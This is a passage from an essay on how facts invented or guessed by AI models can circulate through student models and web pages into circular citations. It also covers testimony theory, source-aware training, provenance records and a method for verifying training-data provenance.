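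Druck and Smith left out factual questions, because a question with one right answer should get the same answer every time. So they didn't show that a false date would spread like this, and they retrained no models. But it could happen if a teacher model guesses "1874" and a student model repeats it to a user who puts it on a web page about the town. The next time somebody asks, a search tool could find the page and the model could cite it. The answer would then have a source that anyone can look up, even though the page's author got the date from the model.

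This circle is worse than having no source, because a user can at least see when a reference is missing. The user might detect the circle if they think to compare the page's publication date with the date of the student's training.

### What a user can check

How much a user needs to check depends on which side is right in a long dispute about testimony. Reductionists, among whom Coady counted Hume, say hearers need positive reasons for thinking a report reliable, while non-reductionists say hearers may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony challenges each side with an example. If you ask a stranger in a foreign city for directions and they tell you that your hotel is three blocks away, you seem entitled to believe them, though you have hardly any evidence about them. If aliens dropped a notebook in what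 looks like English, according to which tigers had eaten some of their friends, you would have no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be rash to believe it.

A chatbot's answer about Mill Bridge falls between these two cases. Unlike the notebook, it is in ordinary English and usually concerns things that people have written about. But the person in the street probably walks past the hotel every day, which is an excellent reason to trust their directions. The user has no comparable reason to trust the student about an obscure bridge. Non-reductionism doesn't justify the user's trust either, because anyone who has heard that models invent details about little-known subjects already has a reason to doubt the answer.

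With a named source, a user can make that general doubt specific by checking the newspaper's other dates, whether it had a reason to flatter the railway company, and whether it later retracted the report. With only the student's answer, the user can consult the student's overall record, but that provides almost no evidence about a rare fact. Asking the question several times in different words would show whether the student's answer is stable, but it would be just as stable if the student had learned a guess from an article.

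Once the newspaper and the page are gone, the student may hold one of the last traces of the date. By an externalist's standards, it may know something that no living person does. Yet no user could learn the date from it with much confidence, because its answer looks the same as that of a student whose teacher made the date up.

### Keeping a record of the source

Developers could prevent much of this. In source-aware training, a developer gives each training document an identifier and teaches the model to produce that identifier along with facts from the document. The PleIAs researchers took a similar approach, training their models on answers that cite passages from Wikipedia.

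If the identifier points to the teacher's article, the student can truthfully cite that article, but the user learns only that a model wrote it. A more useful record would also give the address of the history page, the date of the crawl, and whether the teacher had the page in view. For source-in-view generation, the developer can easily record this, because they have the page's address when the teacher rewrites it. From-memory generation has no address to record, but noting its absence would still be valuable, because it would distinguish articles based on a known page from those generated only from a teacher's weights.

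Such records would also help with corrections. A developer who learned of the newspaper's retraction could find all the texts derived from its reports and drop them from the next training run. The current student's weights would stay the same, but the developer would at least know which of the student's answers to warn people about. The records would also show that 100 articles came from one page.

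When nobody has kept records, researchers can try to work backward from the finished model. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the owner of an image generator to test whether someone used its pictures without permission to train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The owner generates two new sets of pictures, trains their own classifier on one set, and tests both classifiers on the other. Classifiers trained on the same generator's pictures should do about equally well, so if the suspect classifier does much worse than the owner's, the owner concludes that it was not trained on those pictures. The method was correct more than 99 per cent of the time in experiments with four generators, and it needs only the suspect classifier's answers.

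Xie and colleagues' method identifies the generator of a picture. A version for text could reveal that two chatbots had the same teacher, so a user would know not to count them as two independent sources. It could not trace information back further than the teacher, so it could not show, for example, that the date of a bridge had come from a newspaper.

Developers may not see the need to trace where their data came from if a model performs well without that information. Offenhuber calls this shift, from tracing data to testing the next model, an "inversion of provenance". If a vision system fails to recognize people in hats, a developer adds hats to the training pictures. It doesn't matter that the people pictured weren't wearing them. For rare brain tumors, developers can generate scans of patients who never existed, train a model on them, and test whether it finds real tumors.

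That is reasonable as long as there are real tumors to test the model on, because the final test can replace a record of origins. Testing also works for arithmetic, and for bridges whose dates are still in an archive. But good performance on other questions can't confirm the date of Mill Bridge, and the newspaper that could have confirmed it is gone.
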